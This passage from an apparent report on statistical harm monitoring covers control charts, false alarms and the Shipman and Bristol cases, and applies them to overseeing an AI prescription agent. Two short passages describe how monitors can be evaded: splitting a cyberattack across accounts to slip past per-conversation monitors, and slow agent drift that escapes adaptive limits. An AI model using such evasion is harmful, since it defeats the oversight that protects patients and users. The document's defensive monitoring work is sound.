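The study's more important finding is that a cluster of deaths picked out in hindsight is weaker evidence than the same cluster in operations named in advance. If the true death rate is 15%, the chance that eight or more patients die in ten operations named in advance is about 0.002%. The chance that this happens in some run of ten during the whole series is 0.2%, a hundred times higher. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that if people choose the rule only after the deaths have alarmed them, nobody can calculate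 the false alarm rate. The newspapers' figure of 80% also depended on how they counted deaths. By the 30-day definition, five of the last ten patients had died.

An AI operator could easily make the same mistake after a bad week by trying several tests and reporting the most striking result. It should therefore fix the outcome, the size of harm to detect, and the threshold before launch, and record any later change.

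### Setting the threshold from costs

Imperial College sets its charts so that each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months. The threshold needs to be strict because Imperial watches 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every acute hospital trust in England, and false alarms would otherwise outnumber real ones. For a single chart, that standard means about one false alarm in a thousand years. If the prescription agent's operator adopted it, the excess visits before an alarm would rise from 15 to about 34 when the odds double, and from 41 to about 180 when the odds rise by 10%.

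Manufacturers have long set alarm limits by cost. *Markov Chain-based Cost-Optimal Control Charts for Healthcare Data* (Dobi and Zempléni, 2019) traces this approach to Duncan's 1956 work and adapts it to patients. The method adds up the average costs of taking measurements, investigating false alarms, making repairs and running while something is wrong, then chooses the limit and the time between measurements that minimise the total. For cholesterol checks on Hungarian patients at risk of heart disease, the best settings differed somewhat from the ones doctors used. The method also accounts for how much the cost varies, because a low average can hide an occasional very expensive failure.

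The prescription agent needs only a short version, since its outcomes are recorded anyway and a fault has to be repaired whenever it comes to light. Let F be the cost of investigating a false alarm, V the cost of one excess hospital visit, and L the number of cases between one fault and the next. The cost that depends on the threshold is then:

cost per fault = F × L / (cases until a false alarm) + V × (excess visits until the alarm)

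Suppose a fault that raises the odds by 20% occurs once every two years, or once every 730,000 cases. The last two columns show the total burden, measured in investigations.

| Threshold h | False alarms in two years | Excess visits until the alarm | Cost if a visit costs as much as an investigation | Cost if a visit costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 4 | 182 | 217 |
| 2 | 29 | 12 | 41 | 150 |
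| 3 | 8 | 22 | 30 | 226 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 32 | 35 | 324 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 43 | 44 | 428 |

If a visit and an investigation cost the same, the best threshold is about 3, which gives a false alarm roughly every three months. If a visit costs ten times as much as an investigation, the best threshold is about 1.6, which gives a false alarm every two weeks. The 30-day lag adds the same number of excess visits in every row, so it makes a fault much more expensive but doesn't change the best threshold.

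All three inputs are hard to know. An investigation can take a lot of work. In the English cases that Cecil and colleagues examined, hospitals reviewed a median of 24 patients' notes per alert, and the regulator kept cases open for a median of 23 weeks. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may also stop taking the chart seriously. The frequency of faults is the hardest to guess. Claude Code had three in under two months, so one every two years may be optimistic, and more frequent faults would justify a lower threshold. Rough guesses are good enough near the minimum. With equal costs, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 increases the total by only about a sixth.

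The operator can also reduce the cost of investigations by doing them in stages. A total of 2, which a normal agent would reach about every 25 days, could trigger an automatic check for missing records, duplicated visits or a change in the patients. At a total of 4, which a normal agent would reach about every 284 days, the operator could ask clinicians to read the files. If the odds rose by 20%, the total would reach 2 after about six days' worth of patients and 4 after about 16, so the automatic checks would have about ten days to run before the clinicians started.

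## Watching many doctors, hospitals or deployments at once

With a threshold of 6.9, the operator of one prescription agent gets a false alarm about every 326 days. A regulator that ran the same chart for 1,000 equally busy deployments would get about three false alarms a day. If an update then doubled the odds of a hospital visit at one deployment, the real alarm would come about two days after the first complete results, and the regulator would get about six false alarms in those two days.

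### How many alarms are real

Suppose the regulator instead checks each deployment's total once a month. A normal deployment averages 300 hospital visits among 30,000 patients. One of the 1,000 deployments is harmful and averages 360, a rate of 1.2%.

| Visits needed for an alarm | False alarms a month | Chance of catching the harmful deployment | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 45 | 95% | 98% |
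| 340 | 12 | 86% | 93% |
| 350 | 2.5 | 71% | 78% |
| 360 | 0.4 | 51% | 44% |
| 370 | 0.05 | 30% | 14% |

With the limit at 330 visits, a normal deployment has less than a 5% chance of an alarm, yet 49 out of 50 alarms are false because normal deployments are far more common than harmful ones. If 50 of the 1,000 deployments were harmful, the same limit would give a false discovery rate of about 47%. The chance that an alarm is real therefore depends on how common harmful deployments are as well as on the threshold.

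The American company HealthGrades gave hospitals one star or five stars if their results fell outside the central 90% of the range expected from chance. Chance alone would put 5% of perfectly average hospitals in each group, and the company reported 10–15% in each. As Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, this suggests that between a third and a half of the labels were wrong.

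A regulator can also choose the false discovery rate directly. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It ranks units by *P-value*, the chance that a normal unit would do at least as badly, and loosens the P-value limit when many units look bad. With 1,000 units and a target of 10%, the procedure flags the worst unit if its P-value is at most 0.0001, the two worst if both are at most 0.0002, or the ten worst if all are at most 0.001.

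Spiegelhalter and colleagues, several of whom worked for England's health regulator, found it hard to justify such moving limits to a general audience. The limit needed to keep the false discovery rate below 10% was usually near 0.001, so the regulator fixed it there.

### When normal units differ

The table assumes that every normal deployment has a rate of exactly 1%. In practice normal rates differ, since one clinic may have frailer patients than its records show and another may be next door to a hospital. After the Shipman case, a pilot scheme for charting family doctors' death rates flagged many doctors only because they looked after elderly people in care homes.

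Spiegelhalter and colleagues list several causes of this overdispersion. Risk adjustment may be poor, or the measure may reflect local policy more than chance. Very large units can show statistically clear differences that have no practical importance. Some units may really be worse than others.

Suppose the true rates of normal deployments vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, or 15 visits a month. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of 17.2 visits, so the combined standard deviation is √(15² + 17.2²), or about 22.8. With the limit at 360 visits, the regulator would get about five false alarms a month instead of 0.4.

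The correction has four steps:

1. Give each unit a z-score, which is its observed count minus its expected count, divided by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. (For counts, Spiegelhalter and colleagues take square roots first, to make the scores more symmetrical.)
2. Rank the scores and pull in the extremes. For example, replace the highest 10% with the score at the edge of that group, and do the same for the lowest 10%. This keeps a few harmful units from making the normal variation look larger than it is.
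3. Average the squares of the scores. The result, φ, should be about 1 if units differ only by chance. For these deployments its true value is about 1.8.
4. Widen the limits. The *multiplicative* method multiplies the chance standard deviation by √φ. The *additive* method estimates how much the units' true rates vary and adds that variance to the variance from chance.

Pulling in the extreme values also removes some ordinary variation, so the estimate tends to be too low. A further adjustment can correct this, but Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally left it out because it made the limits rather wide.

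The choice of correction can determine whether a bad hospital stands out. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths after emergency admission at 168 English hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals) in the third quarter of 2006. The multiplicative correction doubled the width of the limits, and Mid Staffordshire, where investigators later found sustained excess deaths, fell inside them. It stayed outside the limits with the additive correction, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend because it usually fits the data better.

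Either way, the regulator loses sensitivity. To get back to 0.4 false alarms a month, it would have to raise the limit from 360 visits to about 378, which would lower the chance of catching the harmful deployment in a given month from 51% to about 23%.

Waiting for more data helps less than usual, because a clinic with unusually frail patients will probably still have them next year. If normal rates have a standard deviation of 5% of their average, a 20% rise can never stand out by more than four standard deviations, and a 5% rise can never stand out by more than one. The correction also treats real differences in quality as normal, so if many hospitals gave poor care, the limits would widen to include them.

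The regulator can also chart each unit against its own past, which removes stable differences between units. For stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, both kinds of chart would have crossed a warning level in July–September 2007 and an alarm level in January–March 2008.

### England's mortality alerts

The regulator, then called the Healthcare Commission, began following up mortality alerts in 2007. With about 1,200 patient groups at each of 160 trusts, it could have up to 200,000 CUSUM charts running at once. At a limit of 0.001, about 200 of them would cross the limit at any time by chance alone. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter, presumably in part because the regulator merged small patient groups.

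Staff first checked whether an alert came from how a hospital recorded its data or from an unusual mix of patients. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, they raised 42 with the trusts concerned. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts the regulator handled led to an improvement plan.

Mid Staffordshire set off alerts from mid-2007, both in the regulator's system and in a separate one at Imperial College London. The trust repeatedly blamed the alerts on how it coded diagnoses. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found many organisational failures as well as the excess deaths.

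According to Cecil and colleagues, Imperial's system generated 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. Imperial sent 654 to trusts and withheld the rest, mainly because they involved few expected deaths or repeated a recent alert. By 2016, 87% of acute trusts had received at least one alert.

If about 150 trusts each have 122 charts, and each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, chance should produce about 19 alerts a year. The system generated about 90. So if the risk adjustment was sound, chance explains about a fifth of the alerts, and the rest had some other cause, though not necessarily bad care.

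Cecil and colleagues examined what happened to 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator, by then the Care Quality Commission, asked for an investigation of 154 of them.

| What the trust reported | Share of the 154 investigations |
|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 69% |
| Coding problems | 50% |
| Failings that may have affected outcomes | 25% |
| Nothing to improve, or only an unusual mix of patients | 13% |

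The categories overlap. The 69% is less impressive than it sounds, because reviewers who know about an alert are looking for something wrong, and nobody reviewed comparable files at trusts without one. Other researchers have found avoidable deaths at every hospital they sampled. Trusts with repeated alerts for the same condition were less likely to report problems with care than trusts with a single alert (52% against 75%). The numbers are small, but stable differences that the risk adjustment missed would produce this pattern.

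The Healthcare Commission's separate inspection programme did have a control group. Inspectors visited the trusts that looked riskiest on a wide range of data, plus a random sample of the others. In 2006 they rejected 26% of the riskier trusts' claims to meet a standard, compared with 13% in the random sample. The data helped identify problems, but reviewing only the flagged trusts would have made the data seem much more useful than they were. An office that monitors AI deployments could also investigate a few at random each month, without telling the reviewers which ones had set off an alarm.

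### A signal system for maternity units

In December 2025, NHS England announced the national launch of the Maternity Outcomes Signal System, or MOSS (*NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns*, 2025). An inquiry into poor maternity care in East Kent had recommended a similar system. MOSS counts stillbirths and deaths within 28 days of birth among babies born at term, and it updates every day. When MOSS flags a unit, the unit's senior staff must check the safety of care during labour within eight working days.

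The method is a CUSUM chart designed to detect a death rate twice the national rate. For a normal unit, NHS England's *Annex 4* gives an average run length of 20 before an amber signal and 100 before a red one. These figures are apparently in months, since the expected counts are monthly.

NHS England tells hospitals that an amber signal from MOSS means a 95% chance that the increase is real, and a red signal 99%. This confuses the chance that a unit with no real increase triggers a signal with the chance that a signal is false. The *Annual Report 24/25* of MNSI, the national programme that investigates maternity incidents, counts 120 trusts with maternity services. If each had one unit and no unit had a real increase, MOSS would still produce roughly six false amber signals a month and 14 false red ones a year.

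The thresholds may still be sensible. Eight days of checking is a small burden if it prevents a baby's death, and NHS England's *Annex 5* compares MOSS to a smoke alarm. *Annex 5* also says that MOSS does not adjust for ethnicity, deprivation or congenital conditions because NHS England feared that adjustment would hide real problems. NHS England accepts that hospitals with newborn intensive care and heart surgery may trigger signals more often. It is deliberately accepting overdispersion, which works only if staff at those hospitals keep taking the signals seriously.

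NHS England also reports that MOSS would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, all of which had serious maternity failures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with those run lengths a normal unit would have about a 45% chance of a red signal within five years and about a 95% chance of an amber one. A fair test would also count the signals at units that had no such failures.

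Early results are local and sparse. Oxford University Hospitals' *Perinatal Quality Oversight Model Report* (2026) records no MOSS alerts up to 30 June 2026. That day, a national investigation published its findings on Oxford's maternity services, and the trust accepted in its *National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation* (2026) that families had experienced failings in care. Those failings may have involved earlier years or harms other than deaths at term, so MOSS didn't necessarily miss anything it was designed to detect. But a family could easily mistake the absence of alerts for proof of good care.

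### A thousand copies of one model

Errors at different hospitals are roughly independent, since a surgeon's mistake in Leeds doesn't cause one in Oxford. But clinics that use the same AI model can all receive a faulty update overnight, so their errors are linked. If every clinic's rate of bad outcomes rises from 1% to 1.2%, the average rises too, and no clinic looks unusual beside the others.

Suppose 1,000 clinics each send the agent 20 requests a day, and 50 of them use the same drug database. The table shows by how many standard deviations each of three faults would raise hospital visits after 30 days.

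| Fault | One affected clinic | The 50 clinics with the shared database | All 1,000 clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model update raises every clinic's rate to 1.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| A database error raises the 50 clinics' rate to 1.5% | 1.2 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| A bad prompt raises one of those clinics' rate to 3% | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A fault is easiest to see on a chart that covers exactly the clinics that share it. The operator should therefore pool the agent's copies to look for faults in the model, and compare them to look for faults that come from a clinic's prompt, tools or patients. Besides the main chart, the operator needs one for each clinic and a few for shared components. The clinic charts need a strict limit because there are so many of them. If a normal clinic averages six visits a month, a limit of 18 would produce less than one false alarm a year across all 1,000 clinics.

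Pooling reduces chance variation, but it can't correct a wrong expected rate. The operator expects 6,000 visits across the 1,000 clinics in 30 days, with a standard deviation of 77. If the true normal rate is 5% higher than the operator thinks, the clinics will have 300 extra visits even with a harmless agent, an excess of almost four standard deviations. The operator therefore still needs the lottery that sends some patients to doctors.

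Shared causes also make false alarms arrive in bursts. A flu outbreak could push hundreds of clinic charts over their limits in the same week, after months without an alarm. Those alarms would be strong evidence that something had changed everywhere, but not hundreds of independent findings against the agent. If visits had risen just as much among the doctors' patients, flu would be a more likely explanation than the agent.

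Pooling can also help detect deliberate misuse. An attacker can split a cyberattack among many accounts so that each conversation looks harmless, and a monitor that scores one conversation at a time may miss the attack. Suppose each of 30 conversations is only 1.2 times as probable in an attack as in innocent use. If the conversations are otherwise independent, their combined likelihood ratio is about 237.

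It is hard to know which 30 belong together. *Stateful* monitors, which keep information from earlier conversations, can group similar ones across accounts and send the most suspicious groups to a language model to read closely. In simulations from 2026, this caught split attacks earlier than scoring each conversation separately. The advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew, as one would expect, because some of the millions of ordinary conversations will form suspicious-looking groups by chance.

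Anyone charting a whole population of agents also has to decide what counts as normal when the population changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned by asking each other questions. Limits fixed early in the run raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits based on the most recent 200 steps mostly avoided this. But when one agent shifted to giving useless replies over 800 steps, the 200-step limits moved with the change and the chart mostly raised no alarm, even as the other agents became less accurate. The same change over 10 steps set off clear alarms.

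Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off between flagging legitimate change and missing slow harm applies to every monitor. But their chart compared the agents only with the agents' own past answers. The prescription agent's operator can largely avoid the trade-off by updating the expected rate using only data from the doctors' patients.

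## Testing the design on known cases: Shipman and Bristol

A design that works in theory can fail on real records, so before launch the operator can run the chart on old records from a unit that later turned out to be harmful, to see when it would have raised an alarm. Few such units exist, and the next one may do harm in a different way, so it also makes sense to add simulated offenders to ordinary records and count how many the chart flags. Researchers in Britain did both after Harold Shipman was convicted.

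### Counting Shipman's victims

In January 1986 Shipman arranged to visit an 81-year-old patient who had a bad chest. Her family found her dead on the sofa. Sixteen years later, a public inquiry concluded that Shipman must have killed her, almost certainly with an injection of diamorphine, a strong opioid. The inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones, mostly older women (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*).

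The government's chief medical officer asked Professor Richard Baker to review Shipman's practice, and Baker reached a similar total without judging individual deaths. In his 2001 audit, he counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice, and compared that count with the number expected from other local family doctors. Among people aged 65 or over, the excess by 1998 was 175 women and 49 men, or 224 in all. That is between the inquiry's 215 confirmed victims and its 260 confirmed or probable victims.

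This is good evidence that a count can measure harm accurately even when most individual records look innocent. But Baker knew which doctor to examine, and he could count the kind of death that Shipman tended to cause. A monitor set up in the 1970s would have had to watch every doctor and guess what a murderer might do.

### When the alarm would have come

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied Wald's test to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. Depending on the data source and comparison they used, the alarm came in 1985, almost 13 years before Shipman's arrest in 1998, or not until 1997, when most of his victims were already dead. Spiegelhalter and Best mention only the earlier date.

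It isn't clear how many people Shipman had killed by the end of 1985. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (Spiegelhalter, 2024) says the alarm would have come after about 40 deaths, but the 2004 article describes the woman who died in January 1986 as the 65th victim. The two figures may count different things. On these figures, roughly 195 to 220 of the 260 confirmed and probable deaths came later, and a successful investigation might have prevented them.

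The early alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors. When researchers later tried to compile these rates from national records, they found usable data only from 1993 onwards.

Nobody knows how many of the at least 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have set off the same alarm as Shipman despite being innocent. Spiegelhalter's chart of the Shipman data shows limits for error rates from one in 100 down to one in a million, but those rates ignore overdispersion. A good doctor who supports many dying patients at home could therefore cross even the strictest limit.

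### Why Bristol stood out more clearly

In the same 2003 paper, Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the test to heart surgery on babies at Bristol Royal Infirmary, one of 12 major centres for children's heart surgery in the United Kingdom. A public inquiry examined the deaths there between 1984 and 1995. The researchers found that the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, a national record of operations and deaths, was published. The hospital could count its own deaths as they happened, but it needed figures from elsewhere to know how many to expect.

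A separate analysis for the inquiry compared Bristol with the other 11 centres and found that, between 1991 and 1995, babies under one who had open-heart surgery at Bristol died at about twice the rate of those elsewhere. The register's figures implied 19 excess deaths. At least some of these deaths came after the register could have prompted an alarm.

Bristol was easier to tell apart from its peers than Shipman was, although Shipman's victims outnumbered Bristol's excess deaths by more than ten to one. In a second witness statement, Spiegelhalter (2025) describes "clear water" between Bristol and the other centres, whereas some family doctors had higher death rates than Shipman. This is probably because the other 11 centres did similar operations on similar babies, while family doctors have much more varied patients. Spiegelhalter and Best report that family doctors' death rates differed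 more than 30-fold even after adjustment for age. Having similar peers for comparison can therefore matter more for detection than the number of excess harms.

The 2003 paper also reports applying the test to a team of adult heart surgeons in London, with no significant departure from the expected results. This is reassuring, but a single normal team provides little evidence about how often false alarms would occur.

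### The study of 1,009 family doctors

The Shipman Inquiry commissioned Paul Aylin, Nicky Best, Alex Bottle and Clare Marshall at Imperial College London to run a pilot testing whether routine monitoring was feasible. Their study, *Following Shipman* (2003), ran CUSUM charts on the yearly deaths of patients registered with 1,009 family doctors, including Shipman, in five areas of England between 1993 and 1999.

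The number of doctors who crossed the alarm line is 12 in some accounts of the study and 33 in others. Both figures are correct, but they come from charts with different settings. The researchers converted each doctor's yearly deaths into standard deviations above or below normal, after allowing for age and overdispersion, and then tuned charts to detect increases of different sizes. The figure of 12 comes from a chart tuned to an increase of four standard deviations (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005, *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*).

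| Increase the chart was tuned to | Alarm line | Doctors flagged, including Shipman |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 3 | 33 (3.3%) |
| 2 standard deviations | 5 | About 23 (2.3%) |
| 4 standard deviations | 3 | 12 (1.2%) |

The tuning matters because a chart of this kind rises only in years when the result is closer to the harmful level than to the normal one. If the harmful level is two standard deviations above normal, the total rises in any year above one. If it is four, the total rises only in a year above two. Thomas, in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, reports that Shipman had about ten excess deaths a year in the early 1990s, or 1.7 standard deviations, and nearly 40 by 1998, or 6.6. His early results would therefore have pushed up the total on the more sensitive chart but would mostly have left the other chart at zero. (Thomas describes the stricter setting as a death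 rate "four times higher than expected", which is a different thing. For Shipman, four standard deviations meant about 24 extra deaths a year.)

Even the stricter chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to Murdoch (2024), in *Witness Statement of Edile Mohammed Nur Murdoch*. It also flagged 11 other doctors, probably because of their care-home patients. If the same proportions held for all 27,000 doctors in England and Wales, the stricter chart would flag about 320 of them and the more sensitive one about 880. Shipman, who murdered at least 142 people during the years studied, would not have been at the top of either list.

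The researchers estimated that, over seven years of monitoring, the more sensitive chart had a 97% chance of catching a doctor who murdered ten patients a year, or 82% with the higher alarm line. By the end of those seven years, the doctor would have killed 70 people. The data were also good enough to chart only 37% of the family doctors in the five areas, so a murderer would more likely than not have been missing from the charts.

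The system became harder to run almost immediately because, from 2004, patients registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor. A murderer's results would then be mixed with those of innocent colleagues. For whole practices, the estimated chance of detection after seven years fell to between 41% and 75%.

### Simulated murderers in Scotland

A simulation published in 2008 tested the practice-level system more severely. The researchers created 405,000 artificial patients, about the population of a Scottish health board, in 75 practices of 5,400 each. They based the death rates on Scottish records and made them vary between practices as much as real rates did after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. To represent a murderer, they added 5 or 10 deaths a year to one practice, and they ran the simulation 1,000 times for each year. They put the murderer in a practice with a fairly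 low death rate in some runs and a fairly high one in others, because a practice with a high background rate is already closer to triggering the alarm.

The charts had only three years to detect the murders. The researchers assumed that a murderer who knew about the monitoring would move to another practice before the evidence built up, and Shipman appears to have moved after a near miss. Doctors often move for innocent reasons too. Over three years, 40% of Scottish practices gained or lost at least one partner.

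The researchers tried three kinds of chart, and the CUSUM was the most sensitive. Its chance of detecting the murderer was reliably above 50% only when the murderer killed ten patients a year, or 30 by the end of the three years. It also had a false alarm rate of more than 15%, which would put at least 11 innocent practices under suspicion in a health board with 75 practices.

A rough calculation shows why the task was so hard. In the Scottish data, about 1.1% of patients died each year, including about 0.3% who died outside hospitals and other institutions. The table shows how far the murders would stand out after three years if practices differed only by chance.

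| Murders a year | Deaths counted | Deaths expected in three years | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 178 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Outside institutions only | 49 | 2.2 |
| 10 | All | 178 | 2.2 |
| 10 | Outside institutions only | 49 | 4.3 |

Counting only deaths outside institutions makes a murderer like Shipman twice as visible, but it would miss one who killed patients in a care home. Although an excess of 4.3 standard deviations should be easy to detect, the simulated charts did much worse than that suggests, mainly because normal practices differed in ways that the available records couldn't explain.

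The researchers concluded that monitoring death rates could at best be a backup way to catch an exceptionally prolific killer. They thought it more useful to check each death properly, for instance by requiring a second doctor to certify it. They also worried that after years of false alarms, people would ignore a real one.

A reply in the same journal argued that the main purpose of charting deaths is to improve care, so charting shouldn't be judged by whether it catches murderers. Most alarms should lead people to correct the data or learn something about the patients. The reply compared this to charting patients' temperatures after surgery, which no hospital would give up just because it misses many infections. It also pointed out that 85% of Scottish practices could be followed for ten years, and that an alarm after 30 deaths would have been far better than what happened with Shipman,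 who killed over 200.

The two purposes call for different investigations. A review meant to improve care works best if doctors take part openly, but a murder inquiry has to be secret so that the suspect can't destroy evidence. The researchers also knew of no strong evidence that charting deaths improves the quality of family doctors' care.

The case for general monitoring is stronger for an AI agent than for doctors, because faulty updates are much more common than doctors who murder patients, and an operator can examine software without ruining an innocent person's career. An agent can also produce more data. The prescription agent's patients make about ten hospital visits a day, so its chart would record as many events in five days as a Scottish practice's chart of deaths outside institutions recorded in three years. With that much data, chance is a minor problem, but unexplained differences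 between patients are still a serious one.

### An automated test on heart surgery in Massachusetts

Finding hospitals with high death rates is a more ordinary task than detecting one extreme offender like Shipman. Matheny, Normand and colleagues tried it in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*. They replayed 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts from January 2002 to September 2007 through software that ran a risk-adjusted SPRT. The test looked for a doubling of the odds of death within 30 days, and was set to allow a 5% chance of flagging a normal hospital and a 10% chance of missing a harmful one. Each month the software fitted a new risk model to the previous 11 months of cases.

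The researchers compared the software's alarms with the state's annual reports, which had identified one hospital as having an unusually high death rate every year from 2002 to 2005, and another only in 2004. The software flagged all five of those hospital-years. Among the other 78, it raised one false alarm, at a third hospital in 2002, the first year, when the risk models had the least data. (The paper gives 80 instead of 78, but it examined 83 hospital-years in total, and subtracting the five leaves 78.)

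The software's main benefit would have been speed, because it could have alerted the hospital long before the public learned of the first outlier result, at least two years after the operations. The hospital with repeated bad results later suspended its heart surgery programme temporarily.

Finding all five outlying hospital-years is weaker evidence than it appears. A method that caught only 60% of outliers would still find all five about one time in 13, and four of the five came from the same hospital. The test also used records that state staff had checked by hand, which a live system wouldn't have.

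A bigger problem is that the state's reports are another statistical analysis of the same deaths, not an independent record of which hospitals gave bad care. A harmful hospital that both methods missed would therefore count as a success for the software. This could easily happen, because at the average death rate of just under 2%, a hospital that doubled the odds of death would need roughly 400 operations to reach the alarm limit, and the average hospital did about 290 a year. The researchers restarted the test every year to match the state's reports, so many hospitals with doubled odds would have gone undetected. To find out how many, they would have had to add deaths to the records of normal hospitals and run the test again.

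With only 14 hospitals, a bad one can noticeably raise the average that the state uses as the expected rate when judging it. The state therefore also compared each hospital with a model built from the others, and all five outlier results appeared only in that comparison.

### A test plan for the prescription agent

Tests of MOSS, England's maternity chart, show both the value and the limits of testing on known cases. Murdoch, who chaired the group that designed it, dates its East Kent signal to early 2016, well before the November 2017 case that raised concerns. The chart also reached the threshold in 2011, but nobody investigated that signal at the time, so its meaning is unknown. The group then ran the chart on every English trust's records for 2019 to 2021. Some of the trusts that signalled were in a national support programme for maternity units or joined it later, and others were not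 in it. Murdoch's statement gives no numbers for either group, so it doesn't show how often an alarm would have pointed to a real problem.

The prescription agent's operator could do better with three years of records from before the launch, when doctors handled every renewal. This would take some staff and computing time but would not harm any patients.

To replay the old records, the operator fits the risk model to the first year, fixes the threshold, and runs the chart on the other two. False alarms come 326 days apart on average, so those two years should produce about two alarms. Six or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, and would suggest that the risk model is missing something, such as a bad flu season. The operator should look into each alarm before dismissing it, because the doctors may have had a real problem that nobody noticed.

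**Add artificial harm.** The operator picks a random start date and changes some later patients' outcomes from "stayed well" to "went to hospital". If a patient's expected probability is p and the harm would raise it to p₁, the chance of changing a good outcome is:

(p₁ − p) / (1 − p)

For a 20% rise in the odds, this is about 1 in 80 for the 80-year-old with a 6.3% risk and about 1 in 1,250 for the 50-year-old with a 0.4% risk. The operator then runs the chart and records when the alarm goes off. Repeating this 1,000 times with different start dates would give the detection rate for those two years of records to within about three percentage points, but it can't show how the chart would perform in an unusually bad winter.

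The artificial harm should come in several sizes and forms, because a chart that catches one may miss another:

- a rise in the odds of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% among all patients
- a rise from 1% to 3% among patients on blood thinners only
- one extra death a day, with no change in hospital visits
- faults that last 4, 15 or 34 days and then stop, like those in Claude Code

Someone other than the chart's designer should choose some of the faults and keep them secret until the settings are final. Otherwise the designer may tune the chart to the faults they already know about, as someone who had studied only Shipman might count only deaths at home.

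The operator should compare the replay results with the formulas. For a chart tuned to a 20% rise in the odds, the formula predicts an alarm after about 17 days' worth of patients. If the replays take 30 days' worth on average, the operator should plan for 30 and find out why the alarm is slower. The risk model may be poor, or hospital visits may cluster more than the formula assumes.

For each fault, the operator should publish how often the chart raised an alarm within 30 and 90 days, and how many excess visits had occurred by then. It should also publish the number of false alarms and the faults that the chart missed. The 30-day wait for outcomes should count towards the detection delay. The operator should repeat the test when the mix of patients changes.

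## Investigating an alarm

An alarm shows that there are more bad outcomes than expected, but not why. For the prescription agent, the cause could be a faulty update, a flu outbreak, a hospital that has started sending every record twice, or chance. Investigators have to work out which it is while the agent may still be harming people.

### Which explanation to check first

Hospitals in several countries use a fixed order of checks called the *pyramid model*, which Mohammed (2024) describes in *Statistical process control*. Investigators start at the bottom of the pyramid and move up a level only if they haven't found an adequate explanation. *Using SPC in Healthcare*, a guide to control charts, suggests questions for each level:

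1. Data: have staff coded the records correctly, and has their coding practice changed?
2. Case mix: do the patients have risks that the risk model misses, or has the pattern of referrals changed?
3. Structure and resources: have patients moved to different wards, or has the building or the organisation changed?
4. Process of care: has the treatment changed, perhaps because of a new guideline?
5. Carers: have staff left, joined or adopted a new method?

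Investigators check the lower levels first partly because most explanations are found there. Mohammed and Stevens (2007), in *Performance monitoring in Australia and England*, warn against the "casemix adjustment fallacy", which is blaming poor care for any variation that chance and the risk model can't explain. That variation also includes the effects of data errors and unmeasured risks.

Lower levels are also quicker to check. Suppose a data check takes one day and has a 40% chance of finding the cause, while reading patients' files takes 50 days and has a 10% chance. An investigation that stops when it finds the cause, or after both checks, takes 31 days on average if it starts with the data and about 51 days if it starts with the files.

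The model is less convincing when every check finds nothing. Mohammed concludes that the alarm was then most likely false. That is reasonable for an ordinary hospital, but quiet harm by definition leaves little for a reviewer to find. A witness to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined deaths at an English neonatal unit, took the opposite view of Harold Shipman's results, arguing in a statement that the lack of an innocent explanation would have made his alarm a serious concern.

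### What the Northern Ireland pilot found

A pilot scheme in Northern Ireland applied this order of checks to 114 general practices, using quarterly death records from 1994 to 2001. Before risk adjustment, nearly half of the practices had unusual death rates. After adjustment for age, sex and deprivation, 18 practices (15.8%) still did. Eleven of these had high rates and seven had low ones. (The 15.8% sometimes appears as the share with high death rates, but that share was 9.6%.)

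The investigators attributed all 11 high rates to case mix. Six of the practices had many nursing-home patients, and the other five had very deprived patients with more illness than the adjustment accounted for. Three of the seven practices with low rates had richer and healthier patients than the adjustment accounted for.

This is good evidence that the risk adjustment was inadequate. It is weaker evidence that the care was good, because a practice with many nursing-home patients can also have a careless doctor. The scheme's ability to detect a murderer was untested, because none of the doctors it monitored was a known murderer. It also excluded the 22.5% of practices that had merged or split, and practices could decline to take part in an investigation.

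English hospitals reached very different conclusions about their own alarms. In the 154 investigations that Cecil and colleagues examined, hospitals blamed case mix alone in only 2% and coding alone in 14%. One reason may be that hospital deaths depend more on the quality of care than deaths in general practice do. The method of investigation probably also affected the conclusions, since the hospitals read patients' notes in 140 of the 154 cases.

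### The other doctors flagged with Shipman

The stricter chart in the study of 1,009 family doctors flagged 11 doctors besides Shipman. Mohammed and colleagues investigated two of them. They checked the data and then talked to the doctors, which led them to deaths in nursing homes as a possible explanation. Year-by-year comparisons showed that each doctor's excess deaths rose and fell with the number of patients who died in nursing homes. The risk adjustment had not accounted for where patients lived.

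Another five of the doctors worked in West Sussex, where Billett and colleagues looked at the year in which each doctor's chart had crossed the alarm line. Death rates among these doctors' patients were 45% to 139% above the county average, even after a finer adjustment for age and sex. In total, 257 patients died, about 110 more than expected. Death rates were highest for the doctors with the largest share of deaths in nursing homes, with a correlation of 0.95, though five doctors are very few for a correlation.

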